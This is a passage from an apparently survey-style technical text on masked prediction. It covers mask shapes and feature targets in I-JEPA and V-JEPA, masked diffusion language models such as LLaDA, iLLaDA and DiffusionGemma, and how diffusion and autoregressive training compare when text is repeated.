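The strips help separate two possible explanations, connectedness and depth. They are as connected as blocks and cover the same area, but they gave about the same accuracy as scattered patches. Unlike blocks, they lack depth, because every patch in a strip is close to visible patches above or below it.

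Xie and Alanwar made this precise by describing an image x as a sum of patterns of different sizes. Let P_C be the operation that keeps only the visible patches. If a pattern ψ lies entirely inside the hidden area, then

P_C(x + cψ) = P_C x for every number c.

The visible patches are the same for every value of c, so a model cannot recover c from smoothness alone. A pattern 64 pixels wide fits only inside a hidden area that contains a 64-pixel square, so large blocks hide many such patterns and strips 16 pixels tall hide none.

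The network has to use knowledge of what images contain to predict these hidden patterns. When interpolation from nearby patches is enough, the network can reach a low loss with low-level features. A moving teacher makes this worse because if the student learns low-level features, the teacher soon produces low-level targets, which are easy to predict from those features. Both networks can then stay in that state. Pixel targets don't change with the encoder, which would explain why the mask's shape matters less for them.

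To test this, Xie and Alanwar took the finished encoder from a run with four blocks, which had an accuracy of 61.4%, and used it as a frozen teacher for new students.

| Teacher | Scattered patches | Four blocks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 42.1 | 61.2 | 19.1 |
| Frozen | 67.3 | 68.8 | 1.5 |

Before training, they decided that a difference of at most 8 points would support their account and one of at least 15 would count against it. The result is strong evidence that most of the harm from scattered masks comes through the targets. However, the frozen teacher had learned from blocks, so its features were already good. Repeating the experiment with a frozen teacher trained on scattered patches would test whether low-level targets bring the difference back.

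The result of mixing the masks also fits this account. When a quarter of the images had scattered masks and the rest had four blocks, accuracy was 52.8%, well below the 58.4% expected from a weighted average of the two runs that each used one type of mask. The images with scattered masks may lower the quality of the targets for all the others, though Xie and Alanwar did not repeat this test with a frozen teacher.

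Hiding whole quarters of the image did worse than hiding blocks, perhaps because the nearest visible patch can also be too far away, as in the SimMIM experiments. On video, removing complete frames gave the worst results, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same content. With the block masks of V-JEPA, the video version of I-JEPA, accuracy was 36.0%. Making 100 hidden units inside the blocks visible raised it to 48.7%, while hiding 100 more units outside the blocks gave 33.7%.

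These experiments used small models, one dataset each for images and video, and two runs for most configurations. The explanation did not hold for audio, represented as images of sound frequencies over time. Masking scattered patches gave 64.3% accuracy in recognising sounds, the second-best result of eight mask shapes, while masking four blocks gave only 52.6%. Xie and Alanwar point out that sounds often continue for a long time, so similar amounts of the hidden content were recoverable with every mask. They trained only one model per shape on audio.

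### Pixel targets against feature targets

The argument for predicting features is that the model can ignore details that a pixel model has to predict. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) give the example of the position of every blade of grass in a field. They trained encoders with up to 1 billion weights on more than 1 million hours of video to predict the features of hidden regions. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how actions change those features. Using this network, robot arms in two new laboratories could pick up and place objects. The results show that feature prediction works at scale, but measuring the effect of predicting features instead of pixels requires comparing models that differ only in that choice.

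Bardes and colleagues made such a comparison for the original V-JEPA, training one model to predict features and another to predict pixels. Both had 304 million weights and were trained on the same 2 million videos with the same masks, after a search for good learning rates for each. With frozen encoders, the feature model scored 73.7% and the pixel model 68.6% at recognising actions in Kinetics-400, where visible objects often reveal the action. On Something-Something v2, which depends more on motion, the scores were 66.2% and 66.0%. Fine-tuning on Kinetics-400 reduced the gap on that dataset to 0.2 points. Both models used V-JEPA's large blocks, the type of mask that suited feature prediction in the later study of images.

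*A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) covered more methods and tasks. Englert and Dubbelman used each method to train an image encoder of the same design for 80,000 steps on the same collection of videos, using either single frames or clips. They froze all pretrained weights during testing. Higher numbers in the table are better.

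| Test | MAE, images | I-JEPA | MAE, video | V-JEPA | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet) | 42.7 | 48.3 | 23.6 | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| Segmentation (ADE20K) | 10.2 | 14.3 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 25.0 |
| Actions (Kinetics-700) | 53.4 | 55.2 | 52.8 | 47.5 | 59.8 |
| Motion (Something-Something v2) | 47.8 | 48.4 | 51.3 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| Camera rotation | 86.2 | 39.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 45.2 |
| Tracking points | 70.3 | 66.4 | 71.4 | 64.9 | 66.0 |

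I-JEPA beat the image version of MAE on all six image tests in the study, and DINOv2 beat both. On video tasks, predicting pixels from clips was the best method in four of five tests and beat V-JEPA in all five. The gaps were largest in estimating camera motion, where even the image version of MAE did far better than I-JEPA and DINOv2. Pixio likewise beat DINOv3 at estimating camera pose.

The short training probably favours predicting features, since MAE keeps improving over very long runs. Training for the same number of steps also doesn't mean using the same amount of computation. The video results may differ from those of Bardes and colleagues because of the shorter clips, the different architecture or the masks. Xie and Alanwar found that, with a small model and dataset, hiding V-JEPA's blocks worked worse than hiding random patches throughout a clip, whereas Bardes and colleagues had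 found the opposite at larger scale.

On medical images, whether predicting features works better than predicting pixels depends heavily on the data. Ivezić and colleagues pretrained small models on ultrasound and on microscope images of tissue. They scored the models by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. On ultrasound, I-JEPA beat MAE in all eight tasks, most clearly in detecting fatty liver (98.7 against 65.9). On tissue, MAE beat I-JEPA in four of five tasks, including grading prostate biopsies (81.9 against 64.0). Ultrasound is noisy and the shape of a whole organ matters, while a tissue diagnosis can depend on small local structures. DINOv3 was best on all five tissue tasks, so a feature-based method can preserve local detail if its training encourages this.

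Model size may matter too. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), adding iBOT's masked loss to smaller models had little effect on how well a patch's appearance could be recovered from frozen features, or improved it slightly. In larger models, it made recovery from the deeper layers worse. Pixel and feature losses can also work together. When Englert and Dubbelman added MAE's pixel loss to DINOv2, five of six image results improved slightly, with ImageNet accuracy rising from 62.2% to 62.8%.

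### Denoising without reconstruction

Assran, Bardes and colleagues describe their objective as "mask denoising in representation space". The corruption is the same as in other masked prediction, and only the target differs. If g(x) stands for the teacher's features of the clean input, training minimises

E[ ‖f(x̃) − g(x)‖² ],

and for a fixed teacher the best output is again the conditional mean, E[g(x) | x̃]. Setting g(x) = x gives an ordinary denoising autoencoder, which two of I-JEPA's authors, LeCun and Pascal Vincent, had helped to develop.

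I-JEPA cannot output a restored image, because no part of it turns features back into pixels. To see what its predictions contained, Assran, Duval and colleagues trained a separate image generator on them. The generated pictures showed the right part of an object, such as the back of a bird, in the right pose. Backgrounds and fine details varied from sample to sample, so the predictions did not specify them.

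Predicting features also loses the connection with probability density. Tweedie's formula needs the mean of the clean data, and the mean of g(x) cannot replace it, because g can give two very different images the same features. A masked language model at least outputs a probability for every possible token in a blank, whereas I-JEPA outputs a single vector. Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe a street scene in which the hidden region could contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. I-JEPA's best prediction is an average of the features for these possibilities.

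S-JEPA gives the predictor an additional random input, drawn from a distribution that depends on the visible patches. Different draws produce different predictions, and the spread of those predictions indicates where errors are likely. In matched runs, its representations were also slightly better than I-JEPA's. But S-JEPA models a distribution over the teacher's features, so it still does not assign a probability to an image.

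## LLaDA and masked diffusion: generating text with a mask-filling model

BERT gives a probability for every token that could fill a blank, but it is poorly prepared for writing a text from nothing. It always hides about 15% of the tokens, so it never learns to work with an almost empty text. Masked diffusion models make two changes to BERT's objective. For each training text, the program draws the masking ratio t at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and hides each token with probability t. It then divides the loss on the hidden tokens by t:

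L = E[ (1/t) Σ_{i hidden} −log p(x_i | x̃) ].

In a text of 1,000 tokens, masking 15% hides about 150 tokens, and the loss on each is multiplied by 6.67. Masking 90% hides about 900, and the loss on each is multiplied by 1.11. The weights add up to about 1,000 in both cases, so no masking ratio dominates the loss. With these weights, the loss also gives a bound on the probability of the whole text.

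### A proof for two tokens

Take a text with only two tokens, a and b. Let p(a) be the probability that the network gives to a when both positions are blank, and p(a|b) the probability when b is visible. There are three cases with a loss:

- With probability t², both tokens are hidden, and the loss is −log p(a) − log p(b).
- With probability t(1 − t), only a is hidden, and the loss is −log p(a|b).
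- With probability t(1 − t), only b is hidden, and the loss is −log p(b|a).

Dividing by t leaves a weight of t in the first case and 1 − t in the other two. The average of t between 0 and 1 is ½, and so is the average of 1 − t. The total is therefore

L = ½ [ −log p(a) − log p(b) − log p(a|b) − log p(b|a) ]
= ½ [ −log p(a) p(b|a) ] + ½ [ −log p(b) p(a|b) ].

The first term in the last line comes from predicting a and then b, and the second from predicting b and then a. The loss is therefore the negative log-likelihood averaged over the two orders.

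In the earlier "She flew to" example, an ideal network gives "New" a probability of ½ when both positions are blank, and "York" a probability of 1 once "New" is visible. Filling the blanks in either order gives a total loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is correct for an ending that occurs half the time. The pseudo-log-likelihood, which hides only one token at a time, gave this ending a loss of zero.

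If a model picks one of the two orders at random before writing, the probability it assigns to the text is the average of p(a)p(b|a) and p(b)p(a|b). The negative logarithm of an average is never larger than the average of the negative logarithms, so L is an upper bound on the model's negative log-likelihood. The bound is exact only if both orders give the text the same probability. In the earlier example of contradictory predictions, the network predicted b = 1 with probability 0.6 given a = 1, and a = 1 with probability 0.8 given b = 1. If each token has a 0.5 probability of being 1 when both are blank, the two orders give the text a = 1, b = 1 probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40. The model's negative log-likelihood is then −ln 0.35 = 1.050, and L is 1.060.

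### Longer texts

The same calculation works for n tokens. A particular set of k tokens is hidden with probability t^k (1 − t)^(n−k). Dividing by t and averaging over t gives

∫ t^(k−1) (1 − t)^(n−k) dt = 1 / ( k × C(n, k) ),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets with k tokens. The loss therefore equals the average loss per hidden token with one token hidden, plus the same average with two hidden, and so on up to n. Filling in a text one token at a time in random order leads to the same sum. When k blanks remain, the visible tokens are a random set, and the next token to predict is a random one of the k. So L is the negative log-likelihood of the text averaged over all n! orders of prediction.

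Austin and colleagues introduced masked diffusion in 2021 as one of several ways to corrupt discrete data step by step. Three groups independently simplified its training objective in 2024. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues) expressed the likelihood bound as a weighted average of masked-language-modelling losses. *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data* (Shi, Han and colleagues) derived an equivalent formula and showed that the bound does not depend on how quickly the masking proceeds. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues) extended earlier work by Hoogeboom and colleagues and proved that the diffusion objective is equivalent to prediction in random order. XLNet, an encoder from 2019, was also trained to predict in random orders, but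 mainly to learn representations.

Ou and colleagues also showed that the network does not need the masking ratio as an input. The best prediction for a masked token depends only on the visible tokens, because the masks carry no information about the text. This differs from Gaussian denoising, where the best output for a given noisy input depends on the noise level.

With the simpler objective and better engineering, masked diffusion came close to autoregressive models of the same size. Sahoo and colleagues found that its perplexity was 15% to 25% higher than theirs. Ou and colleagues trained a small model on a public recreation of GPT-2's data, and it had a lower perplexity than the smallest GPT-2 on four of five test collections. The diffusion perplexities are upper bounds, so the true values may be slightly lower.

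### A score for discrete data

Discrete tokens have no score for a diffusion model to learn. In 2023, Lou and colleagues built a diffusion language model that instead learns the ratio between the probabilities of two damaged texts that differ in one token. Like the score, this ratio does not depend on the normalising constant, which cancels out.

In masked diffusion, these ratios are the network's ordinary predictions multiplied by a known factor. Consider a damaged text with m blanks among n positions, and let p(u) be the probability that the visible tokens u occur at their positions in clean text. At masking ratio t, the probability of this damaged text is

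t^m (1 − t)^(n−m) p(u).

If one blank contains the token v instead, the probability is t^(m−1) (1 − t)^(n−m+1) p(u, v). Dividing the second by the first gives

( (1 − t)/t ) × p(v | u).

In the first section's example, "mat" has a probability of 0.6 after "The cat sat on the". At a masking ratio of 20%, the text with "mat" in the blank is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times as probable as the text with the blank. This formula for masking, like Tweedie's formula for Gaussian noise, converts the best possible repair into the quantity that a diffusion model needs.

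Lou and colleagues found that rescaling the network's output improved their model. Ou and colleagues explained why by showing that the scale matches the factor (1 − t)/t, so the network only has to learn the conditional probabilities. The probabilities for each blank must also add up to 1, and Shi and colleagues found that building this constraint into the network made training more stable and improved the results.

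### From blanks to a text

To generate text, the program starts with a sequence of mask tokens, placed after the user's request if there is one. Suppose there are 64 of them to fill in 16 steps. In each step, the network predicts all the remaining masked tokens at once, and the program keeps four of the predictions and masks the rest again. The next predictions can use those four tokens as context, wherever they are in the text.

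In theory, the program should choose at random which four tokens to keep. In practice, it usually keeps those the network gives the highest probability, a method from image generation. This tends to postpone difficult tokens until more of the text is visible. It also means that the model no longer generates tokens in random order, so the training loss corresponds to a different generation procedure from the one used.

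Filling several blanks in the same step causes a more serious problem. Each token is drawn independently, so if "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, the result can be "New Angeles". Filling the blanks in separate steps avoids this error. The size of the error is the mutual information between the two tokens, which is ln 2 here and cannot exceed the entropy of either token. Tokens predicted with near certainty have little entropy, so filling them together is fairly safe, which is another reason to start with the confident predictions.

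Shi and colleagues saw the effect in images, which they treated as sequences of 12,288 colour values and generated in 256 steps. When they filled roughly the same number of values in every step, the Fréchet inception distance was 70. Filling fewer values at the beginning and more at the end improved it to 17. This helps because there is little context early on, and many values still depend on one another.

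### LLaDA

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of this method in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of requests and answers, hiding tokens only in the answers.

Before this fine-tuning, LLaDA scored 65.9 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, about the same as the autoregressive Llama 3 with 8 billion weights (65.4). It did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (70.7 against 53.1), and worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (72.5 against 79.1). Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens. The mixtures of training data also differed, and Nie and colleagues suspected that this explained some of LLaDA's strengths and weaknesses. In a closer comparison, they trained their own autoregressive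 models on the same data, and the two kinds of model scored similarly on six tasks.

Masked diffusion trains a model to predict either line of a poem from the other, whereas an autoregressive model gets direct practice only at predicting the second from the first. To test the effect of this difference, Nie and colleagues took 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems and asked models for the next line or the previous one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

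| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA's results in the two directions are much closer together than Qwen2.5's, as expected, but mostly because LLaDA does poorly on the next line. Its lead over Qwen2.5 on the previous line is 4.4 points, or about 22 poems. The test supports the claim that masked diffusion treats both directions more equally, but gives only modest evidence that it is better at recalling text backwards.

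### iLLaDA

*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, June 2026) described iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA of about the same size. It trained on 12 trillion tokens, then made 12 passes over 25 billion tokens of instruction data. The averages in the table cover eight tests for the base models and seven for the instruction-tuned ones. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, HumanEval tests programming, and MATH consists of competition problems.

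| Test | LLaDA | iLLaDA | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models: average | 51.1 | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| Base models: BBH | 49.7 | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| Base models: HumanEval | 35.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Instruction-tuned: average | 54.5 | 67.1 | 77.1 |
| Instruction-tuned: MATH | 42.2 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| Instruction-tuned: HumanEval | 49.4 | 65.9 | 84.8 |

The two base models are about equal, although Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens. Part of iLLaDA's small lead comes from a new way of scoring multiple-choice answers. The program starts with a fully masked answer, reveals the candidate's tokens one at a time, always taking the most probable one next, and adds up their log-probabilities. This raised the HellaSwag score from 74.3 to 76.6 and the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 60.2 to 60.8. Without these gains, the lead would shrink from about 0.6 points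 to about 0.3. The scores are not true likelihoods, because the program uses the candidate's own tokens to choose the order.

After instruction tuning, iLLaDA is ten points behind Qwen2.5. Nie and colleagues attribute most of this gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not. That is plausible, since the base models' scores are so close, but the researchers did not test it. They also lacked the computing resources to train a matching autoregressive model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

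### Generating text in blocks

Masked diffusion over a whole text has two practical drawbacks. The program has to fix the number of blanks in advance. The network also has to process the whole text again at every step, because each new token can change the representations of all the others. An autoregressive model can store and reuse its calculations for earlier tokens.

Block diffusion, which Arriola and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the two approaches. It divides a text into blocks B_1, B_2, …, B_m and uses the product

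p(x) = p(B_1) × p(B_2 | B_1) × … × p(B_m | B_1, …, B_{m−1}).

The model writes the blocks from left to right and uses masked diffusion inside each one. Finished blocks don't change, so the program can cache their calculations. It can also keep adding blocks until the model produces an end marker. With blocks of one token, the model predicts each token from all the earlier ones. The token is masked with probability t and its loss is weighted by 1/t, so the two factors cancel and the objective becomes ordinary next-token prediction.

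In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) used this connection to convert trained autoregressive models into diffusion models. They treated the original models as having blocks of one token, then increased the block size to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, the full length of a training sequence. After training for a long time at this size, they reduced the blocks back to 32 tokens for efficient generation. During generation, the program accepts every token with a probability above 95%. If too few tokens pass, it accepts a fixed number of the most probable ones.

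The larger of the two resulting models has 100 billion weights and averaged 73.18 on 47 tests. Its autoregressive counterpart, Ling-flash-2.0, scored 72.15, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, another autoregressive model, scored 73.60. The smaller diffusion model, with 16 billion weights, scored 64.34, against 65.77 for its counterpart. At both sizes, conversion kept the average within about one and a half points of the autoregressive counterpart's, though the models also went through different training after the conversion.

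### DiffusionGemma: random tokens instead of masks

Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma mainly for speed, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). The lab converted a version of Gemma 4, an autoregressive model that uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion weights for each token. The conversion took less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original model.

DiffusionGemma is a diffusion language model that corrupts text with random tokens instead of masks. It replaces each token, with probability t, with one drawn at random from the vocabulary. The input does not mark which tokens were replaced, so the network has to predict all 256 tokens of a block, and the loss covers all of them. BERT's random replacements create the same problem for a small share of the tokens.

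Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* explains this choice by noting that in standard masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once it has filled a blank, even if later context shows that it was wrong. DiffusionGemma can replace any token in the current block, but not in finished blocks.

The program starts each block with 256 random tokens. After each prediction, it ranks the positions by entropy, from most to least certain. It accepts tokens in that order until the entropies of those already accepted add up to more than 0.1 nats, then puts new random tokens in all other positions. This limits the error from drawing tokens independently, which cannot exceed the sum of the accepted tokens' entropies excluding the largest. If the two blanks after "She flew to" were the only ones, each would have an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the program would accept just one. If it accepted "New",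 the entropy of the other blank would fall to zero, and the program could accept "York" in the next step.

A block takes about 12 steps on average, so each pass through the network produces about 20 tokens. When a graphics processor serves a single user, it spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, so processing 256 tokens at once takes only about three times as long as processing one. The table compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 when both write out their reasoning before answering. DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, and the middle column shows its results in that mode. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

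| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |

Gemma 4 gets some of its speed from a method that predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them. Without it, Gemma 4 also produces 204 tokens per second. Diffusion is about five times as fast as the best autoregressive setting, but it loses accuracy on harder problems. On AIME, the converted model loses 19 points with diffusion and 4 when it writes one token at a time. On LiveCodeBench, most of the loss also occurs when it writes one token at a time. Parallel prediction may not explain all of the additional loss with diffusion, because the model also writes shorter answers in that mode, and longer reasoning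 often helps.

The speed depends on a second stage of training. After the first stage, the model wrote well with many steps but often got stuck in loops with only a few. The developers then used reinforcement learning to improve the answers while teaching the model to finish in fewer steps. This raised the number of tokens per pass from about 5 to nearly 20.

The advantage also disappears when there are many simultaneous users, because an autoregressive model can then process one token for each of them in the same pass, keeping the processor busy. In the developers' tests, autoregressive generation began to produce more text in total at about 32 simultaneous requests, although they had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for handling that many.

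### How much more training does diffusion need?

Converting an existing model avoids most of the computation needed for pretraining. For models trained from scratch, an earlier study led by Shen Nie, the lead author of the LLaDA papers, estimated that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much computation as autoregressive training to reach the same likelihood. The LLaDA paper cautioned that this figure compared a bound on the diffusion model's likelihood with the autoregressive model's exact likelihood, and that likelihood measures task performance only indirectly.

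In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (October 2026) measured the gap again with about 1,700 models. For each of ten designs, they chose five training budgets and trained models of different sizes on each budget to find the lowest loss it could achieve. They then took each diffusion design's loss at the largest budget and calculated how much computation an autoregressive model needs to match it. The table gives the ratio of the two amounts of computation.

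| Tokens per block | One network, likelihood bound | One network, exact likelihood | Encoder and decoder, likelihood bound | Encoder and decoder, exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 17.8 | 12.8 | – | – |
| 32 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The old scoring method gave 17.8, close to the earlier estimate, and the drop to 12.8 required no new training. The likelihood bound averages over random prediction orders, while the model normally starts with its most confident predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the exact likelihood for the order in which the model would write. At each step, the program finds the blank where the network's top prediction is most confident, records the probability of the true token there, and reveals that token. The order depends only on tokens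 already visible, so the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, as they do for an autoregressive model.

Dividing the text into blocks of 32 tokens lowers the ratio further, from 12.8 to 9.6, even though block training takes about twice as much computation per step. The extra computation is needed because a single network has to process both the damaged blocks and the clean text before them. In the encoder-decoder design, some layers process only the clean text and the others restore the damaged blocks. This reduces the computation per step, and the ratio falls to 7.8.

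Smaller blocks reduce the gap further because they leave fewer kinds of predictions to learn. All the text before the current block is visible, but any combination of the other tokens in the block may be hidden. For each token, there are 2^31 (about 2 billion) such combinations in a block of 32, 8 in a block of 4, and one in a block of 1, where the task is next-token prediction. With large blocks, the network has to use some of its capacity and training to learn to predict from scattered fragments. Wang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that some left-to-right order helps a model learn language.

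However, a model with blocks of four can produce at most four tokens in one pass, so the design that comes closest to autoregressive training gives up most of the potential for parallel generation. The exact likelihoods are also calculated for filling one blank at a time, so they leave out the errors that arise when the model fills several dependent blanks together, which it must do to be fast. The ratio of 3.0 therefore does not show that a model can learn almost as efficiently as an autoregressive one and also generate text as quickly as DiffusionGemma.

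The models in the main comparison had at most 2.1 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues trained each with only one random seed and the same learning rate. They also tested a budget three times the largest in the table. There, for blocks of 16, the losses of the encoder-decoder design and the autoregressive model differed by 0.262 nats per token, close to the predicted 0.257. Accuracy on eight language tests broadly followed the likelihoods, so the remaining gap affects accuracy as well as likelihood.

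### The return of continuous noise

Some researchers have also returned to Gaussian noise for text. They represent each token as a vector, add noise to the vectors, and train a network to remove it. Converting the vectors back to words is difficult because real tokens occupy only isolated points in the vector space. A partly restored vector can end up far from all of them, and rounding it to the nearest token may produce an unrelated word.

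The LLaDA paper cites an estimate that early continuous diffusion models needed 64 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to perform comparably. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study that puts the figure at 20. Other measurements from that year, under similar conditions, gave about 14 for masked diffusion and 23 for diffusion with random tokens. Continuous diffusion is therefore no longer far behind the discrete methods, though all these figures are for diffusion over whole texts rather than blocks.

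DiffusionGemma combines the two approaches. Its text always consists of discrete tokens, but after each step the network also receives an average of the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities it has just predicted. If the network gave "mat" and "sofa" similar probabilities at some position, the average still includes the vectors for both, even when the program has put a random token there.

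## Training repeatedly on limited text: masked diffusion against next-token prediction

Masked diffusion over whole texts needs about 13 times as much computation as next-token prediction to reach the same likelihood, according to Wang and colleagues. Such comparisons usually assume enough new text that the model never trains on the same text twice. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%. Clinical records and text in many smaller languages are already scarce. Developers with spare computing power can train on the same text many times, and the better objective is then the one that lets a model learn more from the repetition.

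### What a repeated token is worth

Autoregressive models learn almost as much from the first repeats as from new text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models for several passes over U unique tokens, D tokens in total. They then worked out how many fresh tokens, U_eq, would give the same loss in a single pass. The average value of a repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U).

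If five passes over 1 billion tokens are as good as one pass over 3 billion, the 4 billion repeated tokens were worth 2 billion new ones, so η is 0.5.

A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes in runs that used up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten passes in runs that used 300. With the amount of text fixed, larger models overfitted sooner. Loss was lowest at about 15 passes with 127 million parameters and at 4 passes with 2 billion.

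### Diffusion overtakes after many passes

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 masked diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens. The models had between 7 million and 2.5 billion weights and were trained for up to 800 passes over the data. On 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models reached their lowest held-out loss, 3.71, after 50 passes, and then began to overfit. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. It also did better on eight of nine language tests, including a set of science questions (68.7% against 58.1%).

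To compare how quickly repeats lose value, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a formula for the effective amount of data after E passes:

D′ = U + U R (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R)).

The larger R is, the more slowly repeats lose value. The fitted R was 31 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models, so 50 passes are equivalent to one pass over about 26 times as much unique text for autoregressive models and 48 times as much for diffusion. The formula fitted the autoregressive results much less well than the diffusion results. It also cannot describe overfitting, because D′ never falls as E rises. Among the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss.

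Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar crossover with more text. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 96 billion tokens in total and varied how many of these were unique. Diffusion overtook autoregressive training with 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, but with more it had not done so by the end of training. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. The crossover came earlier for larger models, as one would expect if large autoregressive models overfit sooner.

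In Ni and colleagues' largest test, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion weights, made about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. The diffusion model moved ahead early on one pair of programming benchmarks and only near the end of training on another pair. They estimated that diffusion needs over 100 times as much training computation as an autoregressive model to reach its best performance. They also showed that diffusion models eventually overfit if the dataset is small enough and the model large enough.

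### Does the variety of tasks explain the advantage?

Both groups attributed much of the advantage to the random masks. On every pass through a ten-token text, an autoregressive model trains on the same ten prediction tasks, one for each prefix. The same text has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible masks, so a diffusion model usually gets a new task. Fresh masks helped in the solvable linear model for a related reason.

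Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this by training autoregressive models to predict tokens in several different orders. The loss fell as they added orders, and with 16 orders it came close to diffusion's. Hiding part of the input from an ordinary autoregressive model did not help. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, hiding 10% of the input did help, but the model still performed much worse than diffusion.

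Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a different conclusion. They trained models with 0.6 billion weights for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. For one model, they kept next-token prediction but hid a random share of each input text, drawn afresh between 0 and 1, as in masked diffusion. The table gives the average accuracy on six language tests.

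| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8 |
| Autoregressive, with masked inputs | 48.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive, with stronger weight decay | 50.0 |
| Autoregressive, with dropout | 51.3 |

Masking the inputs was enough for the autoregressive model to match diffusion, which suggests that predicting in any order and attending to both sides added little. The earlier experiments hid a fixed share of the input, which may explain part of the disagreement. More surprisingly, two standard remedies for overfitting worked better than masking: weight decay and dropout, which here switched off a random 10% of the units in some layers. The diffusion model kept the usual weak weight decay, so this comparison does not show how well diffusion would do with the same remedies.

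### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η × gradient.

Here θ is a weight, η is now the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and the usual λ = 0.1, a weight takes about 6,900 steps to halve once the gradient stops reinforcing it. With λ = 1.6, it takes about 430. Strong decay thus favours patterns that many texts reinforce over details that occur in only one, which may be why it reduces memorisation.

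Kim and colleagues found that the usual weight decay is far too weak for repeated data. They trained autoregressive models on 200 million tokens and tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together. For their largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million at the usual value, but with tuned values the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

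*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then applied strong weight decay to both kinds of model. The table shows the held-out loss after training on 100 million unique tokens.

| Model | 140 million weights | 257 million weights | 664 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, weak decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, weak decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
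| Diffusion, strong decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Autoregressive, strong decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |

With weak weight decay, diffusion clearly outperformed the autoregressive model at every size, as in the earlier studies. Both improved with strong decay, but the autoregressive model then performed better. Xu and colleagues concluded that the earlier gap arose largely because the autoregressive models were not regularised enough.

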